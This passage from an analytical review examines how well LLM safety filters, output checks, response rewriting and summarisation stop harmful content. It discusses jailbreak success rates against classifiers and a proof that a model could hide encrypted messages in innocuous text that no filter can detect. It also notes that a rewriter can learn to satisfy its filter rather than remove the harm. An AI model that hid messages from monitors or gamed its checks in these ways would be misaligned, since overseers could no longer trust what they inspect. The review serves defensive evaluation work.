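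The remaining gap between 3.6% and 5.1% is small enough for errors by the judge, GPT-4o, to matter. On a sample of 400 outputs, its agreement with human annotators was 0.74, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. That is good agreement, but a few wrong labels in every hundred could account for much of what the filter appears to have missed.

The false positive rates are hard to interpret. Every request in this experiment was harmful, so the rates cover only harmless responses to harmful requests. They are weak evidence of how often filters would block harmless responses to ordinary users. Nawal and colleagues also don't explain whether the rate is a share of the harmless responses or of all responses.

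The false positives may occur because Llama Guard reacts more to the request than to the text that follows it. Another experiment by Nawal and colleagues supports this. They gave the filter harmful requests, each paired with a related web page in place of the response, and it flagged 86.1% of the pairs. When they paired the same pages with a neutral instruction to summarise the page, it flagged 35.0%. It flagged 97.1% of the harmful requests alone, so adding the pages lowered detection.

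A miss rate measured with the harmful requests visible to the filter would be too low for any pipeline that separates text from the request that produced it. For example, if an assistant stores an answer in its notes and another program later summarises them, a filter on the summary receives only the innocent request to summarise.

A filter that reads only the response has a different weakness, because it can miss harm that depends on the question. If a man asks a chatbot where his former wife has moved to and it replies with a street and house number, the filter has only an ordinary address to check.

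### An output check behind an input filter

*Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (Cognetti and Krishnamachari, 2026) measured what an output check adds when a filter has already screened the prompts. Jev is a model that returns a probability in answer to a developer's question, such as whether a text is harmful. The researchers used it to check both the prompts and the outputs of a small Qwen model, and tested 720 harmful prompts and 250 harmless ones. They chose harmless prompts that looked alarming, such as a question about how best to choke an opponent in judo.

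Without a filter, the model answered 527 of the harmful prompts (73.2%) and refused 3 of the harmless ones (1.2%). When Jev blocked every prompt that it scored at 0.5 or above, the model answered only 17 harmful prompts (2.4%), but 27 harmless ones (10.8%) went unanswered.

In the third condition, Jev blocked prompts scoring 0.9 or above and let those under 0.3 straight through. For prompts in between, the model wrote a response and Jev scored the response too. This version answered 40 harmful prompts (5.6%) and refused 10 harmless ones (4.0%).

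Most of the protection in the third condition came from blocking prompts. Cognetti and Krishnamachari used saved responses to work out what would have happened without the output check. The system would have answered 47 harmful prompts instead of 40, and refused 4 harmless ones instead of 10. The check therefore blocked 13 responses, seven to harmful prompts and six to harmless ones. One of the researchers read all 13 and found that seven contained harmful content and six were safe.

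The output check did little better after the researchers tuned the thresholds. With refusals of harmless prompts held at 4.0%, a filter on prompts alone let through answers to 4.6% of the harmful prompts, and the best version with an output check let through 3.9%, a difference of about five prompts. When the researchers chose thresholds on 60% of the prompts and tested them on the rest, both versions answered 2.8% of the harmful prompts and refused 14.0% of the harmless ones, because the thresholds chosen for the version with an output check left that check unused.

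These figures count all answers, whether or not they were harmful. A response counts as an answer if it contains none of 14 refusal phrases and Jev doesn't block it. A reader checked a sample of 40 answers that the unfiltered model gave to harmful prompts and found that 34 were harmful. If that proportion held for all 527, the model gave harmful answers to about 62% of the harmful prompts, not 73%. The proportion could be quite different among the 40 answers that got through in the third condition, because 29 of them had passed the output check. Jev scored those 29 without seeing the prompts, so it may have passed some that were harmful only as answers to those prompts.

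The output check added little here, but it may help more against other attacks. The harmful prompts were mostly direct requests, and Jev gave one large group of them an average score of 0.98. When a filter recognises nearly every harmful prompt, an output check can catch little more. With AutoDAN and o3, the prompts were much harder to recognise than the responses, and the output check caught most of the harmful content. The Qwen model's responses were at most 120 tokens long (roughly 90 English words), so the experiment couldn't show whether Jev would catch a long answer that turns harmful near the end.

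### What developers report about their own filters

None of these comparisons includes the classifiers that Anthropic runs alongside its Claude models. Waibl and colleagues left them out because other developers can't install them in their own products. Most of the evidence about these classifiers comes from Anthropic.

Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that the first version of these classifiers reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, so about 5% of the attacks that would have worked still did. The classifiers learn from synthetic examples based on written rules about what Claude may and may not help with. They monitor both prompts and responses, so the 4.4% figure doesn't show how much harmful output the output classifier would miss by itself.

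*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a newer version that evaluates each response in the context of the conversation, to catch replies that are harmful only as answers to a particular question. A check that uses little compute runs on everything, and a second check that uses more runs only on what the first one flags. The system also uses probes, small classifiers that take the model's internal activity as input instead of its text.

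Testers spent more than 1,700 hours trying to defeat the new system. None found an attack that produced answers to all eight target questions as detailed as those of an unprotected model. This is good evidence against a universal jailbreak, meaning one method that works on every question, but it doesn't measure how much harmful output gets through. An attack that got full answers to six of the eight questions would count as a failure, even though each of those answers might be dangerous.

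In a 2025 report on its safeguards, Anthropic concluded that its defences "substantially increase the time and skill required" to obtain dangerous information. Time and skill may matter most against a determined attacker, since someone with enough patience will eventually get past a filter that misses even 1% of attempts. But Anthropic didn't express this conclusion as a number, so it can't be used to compare its filters with other companies'.

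Results measured with the classifiers on apply only to conversations where the classifiers run. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that, according to Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026, the classifiers meant to stop Claude from helping with biological weapons did not run on conversations with contractors for eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026.

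Even a small gap in coverage can outweigh a good filter. Suppose that 95% of attacks meet a filter that lets 4.4% succeed, while the other 5% arrive through a channel with no filter, where 86% succeed. The overall success rate is

0.95 × 4.4% + 0.05 × 86% ≈ 8.5%

which is almost double the filter's own figure. About half of the successful attacks would come through the unfiltered channel. The 5% is invented, and contractors are probably much less likely than the public to attempt an attack. A company that publishes a miss rate should still report how much of its traffic the filter covers.

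### Harm that no filter can detect

The miss rates above are for particular filters, and better filters might lower them. But Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that no efficient filter can detect some harmful outputs. For any language model M, there is another model M′ that takes about as long to run and whose outputs are harmful by some measure, yet no efficient filter can tell those outputs from the outputs of M. This holds even if the filter uses more computing power than the model.

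The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are quick to make but slow to solve, however many computers work on them at once. The standard example uses repeated squaring. For instance, starting with 2 and squaring ten times, keeping only the remainder after division by 77 each time, gives 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16.

Squaring 2 ten times raises it to the power 2¹⁰, or 1,024. Someone who knows that 77 is 7 × 11 can instead divide 1,024 by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60 and use the remainder, 4, as the power. This gives 2⁴ = 16, the same answer. In a real puzzle, the number in place of 77 is so large that nobody can find its factors, and the number of squarings is enormous. The maker of the puzzle knows the factors and gets the answer at once, but everyone else has to do the squarings one after another.

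Ball and colleagues use such a puzzle to hide a message in ordinary text. A language model normally uses random numbers to pick each word, with more likely words coming up more often. M′ replaces the random numbers with an encrypted message and a puzzle whose solution is the key. These look random to anyone who hasn't solved the puzzle, so the text reads like something M would have written. A reader can work out the numbers from the words chosen, but can't read the message without solving the puzzle. The measure of harm then rates each text by its hidden message.

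This makes the harm undetectable by design. The text could be a recipe for leek soup that counts as harmful only because it contains a hidden message no filter has time to decode. A person reading the recipe couldn't decode the message either. Ball and colleagues treat the measure of harm as a stand-in for what happens in the world after someone uses the text, and nobody has to be able to calculate it.

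Most of the harmful text in filter tests isn't hidden this way. A threat is harmful because of what it plainly states, and a filter can read that as well as a person can. Ball and colleagues note that output filters are trivial to build when harmful outputs are easy to identify. Their theorem therefore doesn't explain why OpenAI's filter missed two thirds of Mistral's harmful responses to TAP, and it sets no lower limit on how many such responses a better filter would miss. It also doesn't show that any existing model hides messages this way.

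The theorem is more relevant to outputs whose consequences are hard to foresee. Ball and colleagues give the example of a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending that a firm exclude certain kinds of client. Both a filter and the manager who approves the plan might find nothing wrong with it. The theorem rules out a general guarantee that a filter reading only prompts and responses will catch every harmful output, but it doesn't prove that such a plan is undetectable, since the plan contains no puzzle.

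## Does rewriting a flagged response remove the harm?

Hu and colleagues ran the most complete test of rewriting flagged responses instead of blocking them, and none of the rewritten responses was harmful. But few of them had been harmful before the rewrite, and the system never rewrote the harmful responses that its filter missed.

### Where the filter goes

Hu and colleagues, who work at Microsoft and the AI company Goodfire, compared four filter configurations. Three block whatever the filter flags. One of these checks the prompt, another checks the response, and the third checks both. The fourth configuration checks only the response and rewrites it if flagged. The researchers measured harmful exposure and also usefulness, which is the share of turns in which the user receives a harmless response relevant to the prompt.

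They ran the comparison on their 1,250 hand-labelled conversations and on 5,654 prompts from ToxicChat, a public dataset. For ToxicChat, GPT-5 wrote the responses, a different filter checked them, and other models labelled them.

| Configuration | Usefulness (hand-labelled) | Exposure | Turns blocked | Usefulness (ToxicChat) | Exposure | Turns blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 94.00% | 3.68% | 0% | 95.79% | 1.33% | 0% |
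| Prompt only | 47.84% | 1.28% | 49.76% | 84.31% | 0.28% | 12.84% |
| Response only | 85.68% | 2.40% | 9.60% | 92.55% | 0.62% | 4.07% |
| Prompt and response | 45.84% | 0.96% | 52.08% | 83.20% | 0.19% | 14.04% |
| Response, with rewriting | 95.04% | 2.40% | 0.24% | 95.99% | 0.62% | 0.50% |

Among the configurations that only block, checking the response gave the highest usefulness in both datasets, probably because the models handled most harmful prompts safely by themselves. In the hand-labelled set, only 37 of the 618 harmful prompts led to a harmful response. A prompt filter blocks a request before the model can refuse it.

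The gap of 38 percentage points between the first two placements overstates what users lose, though. The usefulness score counts a refusal in a user's favor if it refers to their request, but gives no credit for a standard block message. Of the 622 turns that the prompt filter blocked, 581 began with a harmful prompt and 41 with a harmless one, compared with 26 harmless prompts blocked by the response filter. For an operator who doesn't mind showing block messages to users who make harmful requests, the difference would be only 15 turns in 1,250, and the prompt filter would roughly halve exposure. That operator should still exempt prompts about self-harm, where a supportive reply could matter a great deal.

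The choice therefore depends on how much exposure an operator will accept. If the limit is 2.40% or higher, the response filter is the most useful of the three blocking configurations. If the limit is between 1.28% and 2.40%, the prompt filter is the most useful, and if it is between 0.96% and 1.28%, only the two filters combined meet it.

These limits apply to a test set in which about half the prompts are harmful. Hu and colleagues also replayed 150,454 inputs from two days of real traffic. Using only the response filter instead of both filters cut the share of turns in which a harmless prompt led to a block from 0.118% to 0.093%, while the harmful-response rate rose from 0.0785% to 0.0798%. Privacy rules prevented anyone from reading these conversations, so an automatic grader labeled them, and nobody had checked its accuracy on this traffic.

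### What rewriting changed

The rewriting system first decides what kind of replacement to write, using probes on the internal activity of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, as it processes the user's prompt. One probe predicts whether the system should refuse or attempt a safe answer, and others identify the subject. Qwen3-4B then writes the replacement, following instructions suited to that case. With probes, deciding and rewriting together took 0.47 seconds on average, compared with 13.8 seconds when a separate language model made the decisions.

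In the hand-labelled set, the filter flagged 120 responses. The system selected refusals to replace 83 of them and rewritten answers to replace 37. After the second screening, it blocked three of these replacements and sent the other 117 to users. Human reviewers judged all 117 safe and relevant, which raised usefulness from 85.68% to 95.04%.

Exposure stayed at 2.40% when rewrites replaced blocked responses, which was the best possible result. A blocked response exposes nobody to harm, so replacing it with a rewrite can raise exposure but can't lower it. The test found no sign that rewriting loses any of the safety that blocking provides.

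Many of the gains in usefulness were also modest for the user. Of the 117 turns that rewriting recovered, 26 began with a harmless prompt and 91 with a harmful one. In most of those 91, the user received a tailored refusal instead of a block message.

### How many rewrites began as harmful text?

The perfect score on 117 rewrites is limited evidence that rewriting removes harm, because only 13 to 16 of them began as harmful text. The filter flagged 120 responses, including 16 of the 46 harmful ones, and the other 104 were already harmless. The system then blocked three of the replacements, which left 117.

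With no failures in 16 attempts, the true failure rate could still be as high as 17%, by the same reasoning behind the 3/n rule for larger samples. With 13 attempts, it could be as high as 21%.

Even these cases may be weak evidence about rewording, because the system replaces some responses with a refusal, which can remove the harm by discarding the whole answer. Most of the harmful responses in the set came from harmful prompts, which the system is more likely to refuse. Hu and colleagues don't report how many harmful responses became substantive answers, but the number is probably very small.

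The ToxicChat results add some evidence. The filter caught 40 of the 75 responses that the grader considered harmful. The second screening blocked 28 of the 230 replacements, so between 12 and 40 of the replacements shown were rewrites of harmful responses. The grader found no harm in any of them, which is compatible with a failure rate of up to 7% if there were 40 and up to 22% if there were 12. However, the researchers had checked this grader against human labels only on prompts, not on responses or rewrites.

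A rewriter may also learn to satisfy the filter instead of removing harm. For ToxicChat, an automatic procedure tuned the rewriter's instructions using a score that weighted passing the filter at 0.6, relevance at 0.3 and a separate measure of harmlessness at 0.1. Clearly harmful text incurred additional penalties, but most of the reward still came from the classifier that would later screen the output. The human review of the other dataset found no rewrites that had exploited the filter in this way, though few of the original responses were harmful.

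Other rewriters may do slightly worse. Hu and colleagues tried eleven versions in all, some using GPT-5. According to an automatic grader, six exposed users to the same 30 harmful responses and five to one or two more. The counts are too small to rank the rewriters. The human reviewers had found no harmful rewrites to test the grader on, so it's unclear how many the grader would miss.

*Correct, Don't Delete* (2026), which is mainly about training models on bad advice, has a larger sample. Corrective rewrites lowered the average bad-advice score of a set of answers from 81.0 to 1.7. A second judge still scored 14 of the rewrites, or 0.8%, above 50, which implies a sample of well over a thousand. This is much better evidence that a model can fix harmful text when told to correct it, at least as judged by other models.

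In the same work, 685 plain paraphrases scored 82.9 on average, against 81.6 for the originals. Rewording alone left the bad advice as bad as before. Sometimes it may have made the advice worse. In one case found by a manual check, "often considered harmless" had become "completely safe".

### What users lose

A safe replacement can still be a poor response. Hu and colleagues reviewed 109 outputs, of which 72 were refusals and 37 were substantive rewrites. The rewrites kept the acceptable part of the request, but their average length fell from 382 words to 248. The average length of the refusals fell from 326 words to 61.

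In several cases related to self-harm, the rewrite left out a hotline or other source of crisis support that the original response had included. The researchers can't say how often this happened because their records don't show how many self-harm cases they reviewed. The measures of harm and relevance wouldn't detect the omission, since a response can be harmless and on topic without a hotline number.

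In another case, a user claimed that members of a religious group were unintelligent. The model's response was safe and explained in detail why the claim was wrong. The filter flagged it anyway, and the system replaced it with a short refusal that cited a policy against stereotypes. Both versions received full marks for relevance, although only the first gave the user a reason to reconsider.

Outputs labelled as rewrites can actually be refusals. On ToxicChat, a model classified 31 of the main configuration's 146 labelled rewrites (21%) as refusals. When the researchers removed the refusal option and told the system to rewrite everything, the share rose to 46%. This version had the highest number of useful outputs, 200 out of 230 compared with 194 for the main configuration, because a polite refusal can count as relevant.

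### Local edits and whole-sentence rewrites

The systems above can discard the original answer, whereas research on text detoxification aims to remove abuse from a sentence while keeping its message. That aim suits an angry complaint, which may make a fair point cruelly, but not instructions for poisoning a dog, where the message itself is harmful and a faithful rewrite would preserve it. Detoxification results therefore apply to abusive language but provide little evidence about dangerous information.

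In *When Does Span-Guided Detoxification Help?*, Park (2026) had a small Qwen model rewrite 60 abusive English sentences in two ways. For the local edit, the model was given a list of the harmful words and told to change only those. For the other version, it could rewrite the whole sentence. Then 31 annotators compared every pair without knowing which version was which.

The annotators preferred the whole-sentence rewrite for 39 inputs and the local edit for 15, and were undecided on 6. Their most common reason for choosing the rewrite was that the local edit hadn't removed enough of the harm (36% of those choices). When they chose the local edit, the most common reason was that the rewrite had changed too much (42%).

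In one example of residual harm, the local edit deleted a swear word from an insult but kept the statement that the person was worthless. The whole-sentence rewrite changed this to a remark that the person didn't seem to be contributing much at the moment. In an example of over-modification, the whole-sentence rewrite turned an accusation of dishonesty into a suggestion that there might have been a misunderstanding, and added an offer to talk to clear it up.

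A local edit can also damage the meaning. The model was asked to fix a sentence that called a comment dumb and told the commenter to think before speaking. It replaced "dumb" with "thoughtful", so the new sentence praises the comment but still scolds the commenter for it.

The preference depended heavily on the type of input. Park divided the sentences into a "strong" and a "mild" group of 30 each. Local edits won 14 to 13 in the strong group but lost 26 to 1 in the mild group. A gap this large would be very unlikely by chance (p = 0.00013). Still, Park assigned half the sentences to the groups by hand and the other half by an existing dataset's labels, and nobody checked the groups independently. All the rewrites also came from a single model. Park doesn't recommend choosing a rewriting method based on this result.

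### Why a combined score can favour either rewrite

Researchers usually measure detoxification with automatic scores. According to *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026), the common ones are a classifier's verdict on toxicity, similarity to the original, and fluency, and some rankings multiply the three. Others use a weighted average. Park examined this one:

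Score = λ × toxicity reduction + (1 − λ) × similarity

The weight λ runs from 0, where only similarity counts, to 1, where only toxicity reduction counts. On the 30 sentences that came from the existing dataset, the averages were:

| | Similarity | Toxicity reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Local edit | 0.911 | 0.424 |
| Whole-sentence rewrite | 0.862 | 0.527 |

On average, the local edits score 0.049 higher than the whole-sentence rewrites on similarity and 0.103 lower on toxicity reduction. With λ as the weight on toxicity reduction, the two combined averages are equal when (1 − λ) × 0.049 = λ × 0.103, so λ is about 0.32. The local edits have the higher average below that weight, and the whole-sentence rewrites have the higher average above it. For the same texts, the share of pairs that the local edit wins falls from 86.7% when λ is 0 to 23.3% when λ is 1.

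So a researcher can get either ranking by choosing the weight. No weight is correct in general, because how much leftover abuse and lost meaning matter depends on who will read the text. Even a weight of 0.5 gives toxicity more influence on the result, because toxicity scores differ more between rewrites than similarity scores do.

Multiplying the scores avoids an explicit weight but can still give odd rankings. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Text Detoxification*, tested several rewriters on 671 toxic sentences for which people had also written replacements:

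| Source of the rewrite | Classed as non-toxic | Similarity | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DetoxLLM | 95.4% | 59.2 | 54.7 |
| YOPO | 82.3% | 89.4 | 62.6 |
| Human writers | 95.5% | 77.3 | 65.4 |
| ParaDetox model | 90.3% | 85.8 | 67.8 |
| Yu and colleagues' best model | 96.0% | 82.4 | 69.6 |

The ParaDetox model scores higher than the human writers because its rewrites stay closer to the original wording. However, the classifier still labels about 10% of them toxic, more than twice the share for the human rewrites, so a moderator would probably not consider the model's rewrites an improvement.

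The best model in the table learned from a reward based on a toxicity classifier and a similarity score, which are much like the measures used to test it. On a noisier dataset, the share of its rewrites classed as non-toxic fell to 71%. Yu and colleagues also report that it handles implicit toxicity poorly, the kind classifiers are most likely to miss.

Yu and colleagues' results can't be compared with Hu and colleagues' because their measures treat refusals differently. One Llama model refused to rewrite 213 of the 671 sentences, and Yu and colleagues counted each refusal as a failure. Many such responses would have received credit under Hu and colleagues' measure of usefulness. Each rule suits its purpose. For example, a person who wants a comment cleaned up has no use for a refusal.

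Setting minimum scores can stop low toxicity from making up for lost meaning. *AMEND* (Wang, 2026) describes a system that writes several candidates and rejects any that score below 0.72 for meaning or 0.70 for fluency. It ranks the rest by a weighted sum, with weights of 0.55 for low toxicity, 0.30 for meaning and 0.15 for fluency. Suppose one candidate changes the subject entirely and scores 1.0 for low toxicity, 0.2 for meaning and 1.0 for fluency, while a faithful one scores 0.6, 0.9 and 0.9. The weighted sum alone would rank the first higher, by 0.76 to 0.735, but the system rejects it because its meaning score is below the minimum.

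AMEND sets no limit on toxicity, so it can select a candidate that still contains some abuse. In the final test, about 12% of the rewrites contained a word from a list of toxic terms. A word list is a weak measure of harm, since it would miss the polite accusation against Dana.

Some studies add measures that could catch the failures in Park's examples. Human raters in *AraDetox* (2026), a study of Arabic dialects, checked whether rewrites introduced new content, as the invented misunderstanding did, and found that the meaning was preserved in 86% to 93% of cases. *Chinese Toxic Language Mitigation via Sentiment Polarity Consistent Rewrites* (2025) compares the sentiment of the text before and after rewriting. This comparison would probably detect a criticism that had turned into praise, even if nearly all the words were the same.

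### What the model judges missed

Park also asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to judge the same 60 pairs. Like the annotators, both models chose the whole-sentence rewrite more often, GPT-4o for 42 inputs and GPT-4o-mini for 46. But neither reproduced the annotators' difference between the strong and mild groups. The annotators were almost evenly split on the strong sentences, where both models still chose the whole-sentence rewrite more often.

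On inputs where both the annotators and the model had a clear preference, GPT-4o agreed with the annotators 67% of the time and GPT-4o-mini 69%. This is no better than always choosing the whole-sentence rewrite without reading either version, which would have matched the annotators on 39 of the 54 inputs (72%) where they had a clear preference.

A researcher could use these judges to find which method people prefer on average, but not which rewrite of a given sentence is better. A rewriting stage needs that sentence-level judgement to choose between versions. Both judges are fairly old models, and a newer one might do better.

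### Rewriting without waiting for a flag

A system can avoid depending on a filter by sending every response to the rewriter. *Steering Multimodal Large Language Models Decoding for Context-Aware Safety* (2025) tested this with models that answer questions about images. GPT-4o read the image, the prompt and the response, and either kept the response or replaced it with something safer. This improved safety, but it did less well than SafeCoDe, a method that influences the model's choice of words as it writes. Rewriting also led to more rejected requests. The rewriter can still miss harm because it has to recognise a response as unsafe before changing it.

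In *Cleansing the Artificial Mind*, Zhang, Jiang and Zou (2026) had models correct themselves partway through a response. Each model first lists words that often appear in its own toxic text. When it later writes one of these words, it checks the sentence and rewrites it if it seems toxic. At most 0.02% of the rewrites scored above 0.5 on Perspective, an automatic toxicity scorer. That figure covers only text that the model rewrote. The model never checks toxic sentences that contain none of the listed words, much as Hu and colleagues' rewriter never received unflagged responses.

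Zhang and colleagues then trained the models on pairs of original and rewritten text. The share of toxic outputs fell from 34–40% to 8–22%, depending on the model, so the models still produced some toxic text even though the rewrites were near-perfect.

TRACE, a system by Garg, Yu and colleagues (2026), changes a model's internal activity as it writes instead of rewriting the finished response. It looks for patterns associated with harmful responses and shifts them towards harmless ones. In six combinations of model and dataset, the share of harmful requests that succeeded fell from between 63% and 87% to between 6% and 59%. The model's refusals of prompts that it had previously answered safely or declined rose by at most 1.2 percentage points. A cruder method, which pushes the model towards refusing everything, reduced the success rate to zero in all six combinations, but the model then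 also refused 93% to 100% of the prompts it had previously handled safely.

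## Does harm survive summarising, translation and repeated rewriting?

Summaries, translations and rewordings aren't usually meant to make a text safer, but in experiments so far, abusive wording usually fades when models reword or relay a text. The conflict or claim behind the wording can last longer, and another model may act on it.

### A clean summary of a hostile conversation

Wang and colleagues ran their paired conversations, with either a hostile or a constructive first agent, as simulated Reddit threads. Each started with a real post from a politics forum and continued with a chain of four replies. The other agents were told only to act as engaged users.

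GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote the replies and updated a running summary of the thread after each one. It was told to keep the summary under 80 words and cover the key points and tone of the discussion. Detoxify, an open-source classifier, then scored the toxicity of every message and summary from 0 to 1. The researchers treated 0.5 as the threshold of a typical filter.

The formula for their sub-threshold propagation gap (SPG) is:

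SPG(τ) = E[tox(next message) | tox(summary) < τ, hostile start] − E[tox(next message) | tox(summary) < τ, constructive start]

E is an average, tox is the Detoxify score and τ is the threshold. The gap would be about zero if the summaries that pass the filter had no influence and nothing else carried the hostility forward.

Across 200 pairs of conversations, every summary scored below 0.5. The summaries averaged 0.085 after a hostile start and 0.0007 after a constructive one. But the messages that followed averaged 0.141 after a hostile start and 0.001 after a constructive one. This difference, an SPG of 0.140, is very unlikely to be due to chance.

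The most toxic 5% of the later messages scored 0.93 or higher, so a minority of openly abusive replies probably accounts for much of the 0.141 average, rather than slight rudeness in every reply.

Wang and colleagues call this effect memory laundering. They give the example of a summary stating that "the discussion has become heated, with participants expressing strong disagreement". Most filters would have no reason to block that sentence.

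### How much of the effect comes from the summary?

In the runs that produced the gap of 0.140, each agent read the summary and the message just before its own, so the agent that replied to the hostile message read the insults directly. To separate the two influences, Wang and colleagues varied what the agents could read. They call the raw messages the transcript channel and the summary the memory channel.

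| What each agent could read | Mean increase in toxicity | SPG | Top 5% of messages scored at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole conversation, no summary | 0.268 | – | 0.935 |
| Preceding message, no summary | 0.166 | – | 0.897 |
| Preceding message and summary | 0.168 | 0.140 | 0.931 |
| Summary only | 0.012 | 0.097 | 0.678 |

The mean increase is how much more toxic the later agents' messages were, on average, after a hostile start than after a constructive one. Adding a summary to the preceding message raised it only from 0.166 to 0.168. Most of the mean increase could therefore come from agents reading the insults themselves.

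The summary-only runs are better evidence for the memory channel because the later agents never saw the hostile message. Their SPG was 0.097, about 70% of the headline figure.

However, the figures in that row of the table are hard to reconcile. The filter passed every summary in these runs, so the SPG excludes nothing and should be close to the mean increase. Instead, it is about eight times as large. Wang and colleagues interpret the difference as a sign that the two measures capture different channels, but the last column suggests a problem with the data. If 5% of the messages scored at least 0.678, those messages alone would bring the average to at least 0.034. For the mean increase to be 0.012, the constructive conversations would then have to average at least 0.022, roughly twenty times their average elsewhere in the paper. The 0.012 is probably too low, or it covers a different set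 of messages.

The SPG also depended on whether the conversation branched. When each message could receive several replies, the SPG fell to 0.049 with the summary and preceding message both visible. The researchers suggest that the hostile message then competes with more messages. Real forum threads branch a lot, so results from a single chain may overstate the effect there, but a private conversation between one user and an assistant is closer to a chain.

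### Cleaning the messages or cleaning the summary

If a summary can hide hostility from a filter, an operator might do better to clean the messages before summarising them. Wang and colleagues compared several safeguards, all of which acted only on text scoring above 0.5:

| Safeguard | SPG | Mean increase in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.140 | 0.168 |
| Rewrite the finished summary | 0.086 | 0.024 |
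| Leave toxic messages out of the summary | 0.103 | 0.041 |
| Replace toxic messages with a placeholder | 0.0004 | 0.003 |
| Rewrite toxic messages | 0.0006 | 0.007 |

The last two safeguards changed a message before it entered either the transcript or the summary, and they nearly eliminated the gap. Wang and colleagues conclude that systems should sanitise text before summarising it, because a summary can remove the signs that a filter would detect. In their examples, the hostile messages scored above 0.9, but the summaries passed.

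This is a sensible precaution, but the comparison supports it less strongly than it appears to in the table. The safeguard was supposed to rewrite only finished summaries that scored above 0.5, and no untreated summary had scored that high, so it should have done nothing. Yet the average toxicity of the summaries fell from 0.085 to 0.012, and the SPG fell too, so something else must have differed between the runs. The experiment therefore can't show whether rewriting a summary works. To test that, the researchers would have to rewrite every summary, whatever its score.

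Leaving toxic messages out of the summary also cleans the input before summarising, but it left a gap of 0.103. Unlike this method, the two successful safeguards changed the message that the next agent read directly, so their advantage may come largely from hiding the insults from that agent rather than from producing a better summary.

There is also reason to doubt the figure of 0.0006. With toxic messages rewritten, the top 5% of later messages still scored at least 0.281, which implies an average of at least 0.014. For the gap to be so small, the constructive conversations would need nearly the same average, but they normally scored around 0.001. The SPG may use the cleaned messages while the 0.281 figure uses the originals. If so, part of the fall is automatic, because the safeguard is designed to remove high scores.

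### A smaller gap on a second model

Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison with Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, again with 200 pairs of conversations. The later agents could read the whole conversation. The figures after the ± signs are standard errors:

| Safeguard | Mean increase in toxicity | SPG |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.130 ± 0.015 | 0.015 ± 0.008 |
| Output filter | 0.061 ± 0.010 | 0.014 ± 0.004 |
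| Rewrite toxic messages | 0.031 ± 0.007 | 0.005 ± 0.003 |
| Rewrite toxic summaries | 0.081 ± 0.013 | 0.003 ± 0.002 |
| Rewrite both | 0.011 ± 0.004 | 0.001 ± 0.001 |

Without a safeguard, the gap was about a tenth of the one measured with GPT-4o-mini, and it was less than two standard errors from zero. A hostile first agent still made the later messages much more toxic on average, but there was little sign of hidden influence through clean summaries.

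Wang and colleagues attribute the smaller gap to stronger safety training in Llama. Another possibility is that some of Llama's summaries scored above 0.5 and were excluded from the SPG. If the filter removes summaries from only one side, the SPG's two averages no longer come from matched pairs, and the hostile conversations that remain may be the mildest ones.

The Llama results also give little support to the rule about placement. Rewriting summaries left a slightly smaller SPG than rewriting messages, but the difference is well within the errors. The output filter replaced toxic messages with a placeholder before they reached the transcript or the summary. Essentially the same safeguard cut the SPG to 0.0004 with GPT-4o-mini, but it hardly changed the SPG with Llama. Rewriting both messages and summaries gave the lowest SPG.

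The researchers also trained Llama to prefer the replies it had given in the constructive conversations, even when the context was hostile. Adding this training to both kinds of rewriting lowered the mean increase to 0.006 but didn't reduce the SPG any further. The training would be of some use to an operator worried about openly toxic replies, but there was almost no hidden influence left for it to remove.

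### Is a hostile reply caused by hidden toxicity?

The experiment used Detoxify both to select the clean summaries and to score the later messages. This doesn't by itself explain the gap, since any constant error would affect both sides of the comparison. But a summary is "clean" only in the sense that Detoxify didn't flag it, and another filter or a person might have flagged some of the same summaries. Detoxify may also have missed later messages that were cruel but polite, in which case the true effect would be larger.

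A stricter threshold might also have helped. Wang and colleagues report that at least 99% of the summaries scored below 0.03. That can't be right if the hostile summaries averaged 0.085 and none reached 0.5, because more than a tenth of them must then have scored above 0.03. If the average is correct, a filter with a very low threshold would have caught some of these summaries but also produced more false positives.

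The two kinds of conversation also differed in more than toxicity. The summary described a quarrel when the conversation had a hostile start and a discussion when it had a constructive one. An agent playing a forum user might reply sharply after reading about any quarrel, even a civil one. A third set of conversations, in which the first agent disagreed firmly but politely, would help separate the effect of hostility from that of disagreement.

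The instruction to record the tone also matters. If the assistant that keeps notes on Tom and Irene had been told to record only facts and decisions, it might have written that the hedge is now four feet high and that the bins go out on Thursday. The next message to Irene might then have been friendly. But the note would be less useful to someone who needed to know that the neighbours weren't on speaking terms.

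Wang and colleagues present their simulation as evidence of a mechanism, not as an estimate of how often it occurs in products. No independent group appears to have repeated the simulation. The run with only a summary makes a real effect plausible for GPT-4o-mini, but its size is uncertain.

### Passing a text from model to model

Psychologists have long studied how stories change when people retell them in sequence, as in the children's game of telephone. In the version with language models, called a transmission chain, each model rewrites the text it receives and passes the result to the next.

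Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, measured toxicity in such chains. They started with 20 texts written by people and ran each chain five times, for 50 steps each time. Depending on the task, the models had to rephrase the text without changing its meaning, write a new one inspired by it, or continue it. The researchers tested six models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and versions of Llama 3 and Mistral. They scored toxicity with Detoxify, the classifier that Wang and colleagues later used.

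In all three tasks, toxicity fell quickly to near zero and stayed there. Other properties, such as how positive the text was, changed much less when the models were only rephrasing. Another experiment with 100 starting texts gave similar results.

To describe where a chain settles, Perez and colleagues fitted a straight line:

Final score = I + s × initial score

I and s come from the data. If s is between −1 and 1, repeating the chain moves the score towards I / (1 − s), which the researchers call an attractor. They define its strength as 1 − |s|, so an attractor is strong when the starting text makes little difference to the final score.

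For example, suppose I is 0.01 and s is 0.05. A very toxic text with a score of 0.8 would end the chain at 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.05. A second chain starting from that result would end at 0.0125, and further chains would approach 0.0105. Toxicity had stronger attractors than length, difficulty or positivity, and the looser tasks had stronger attractors than rephrasing.

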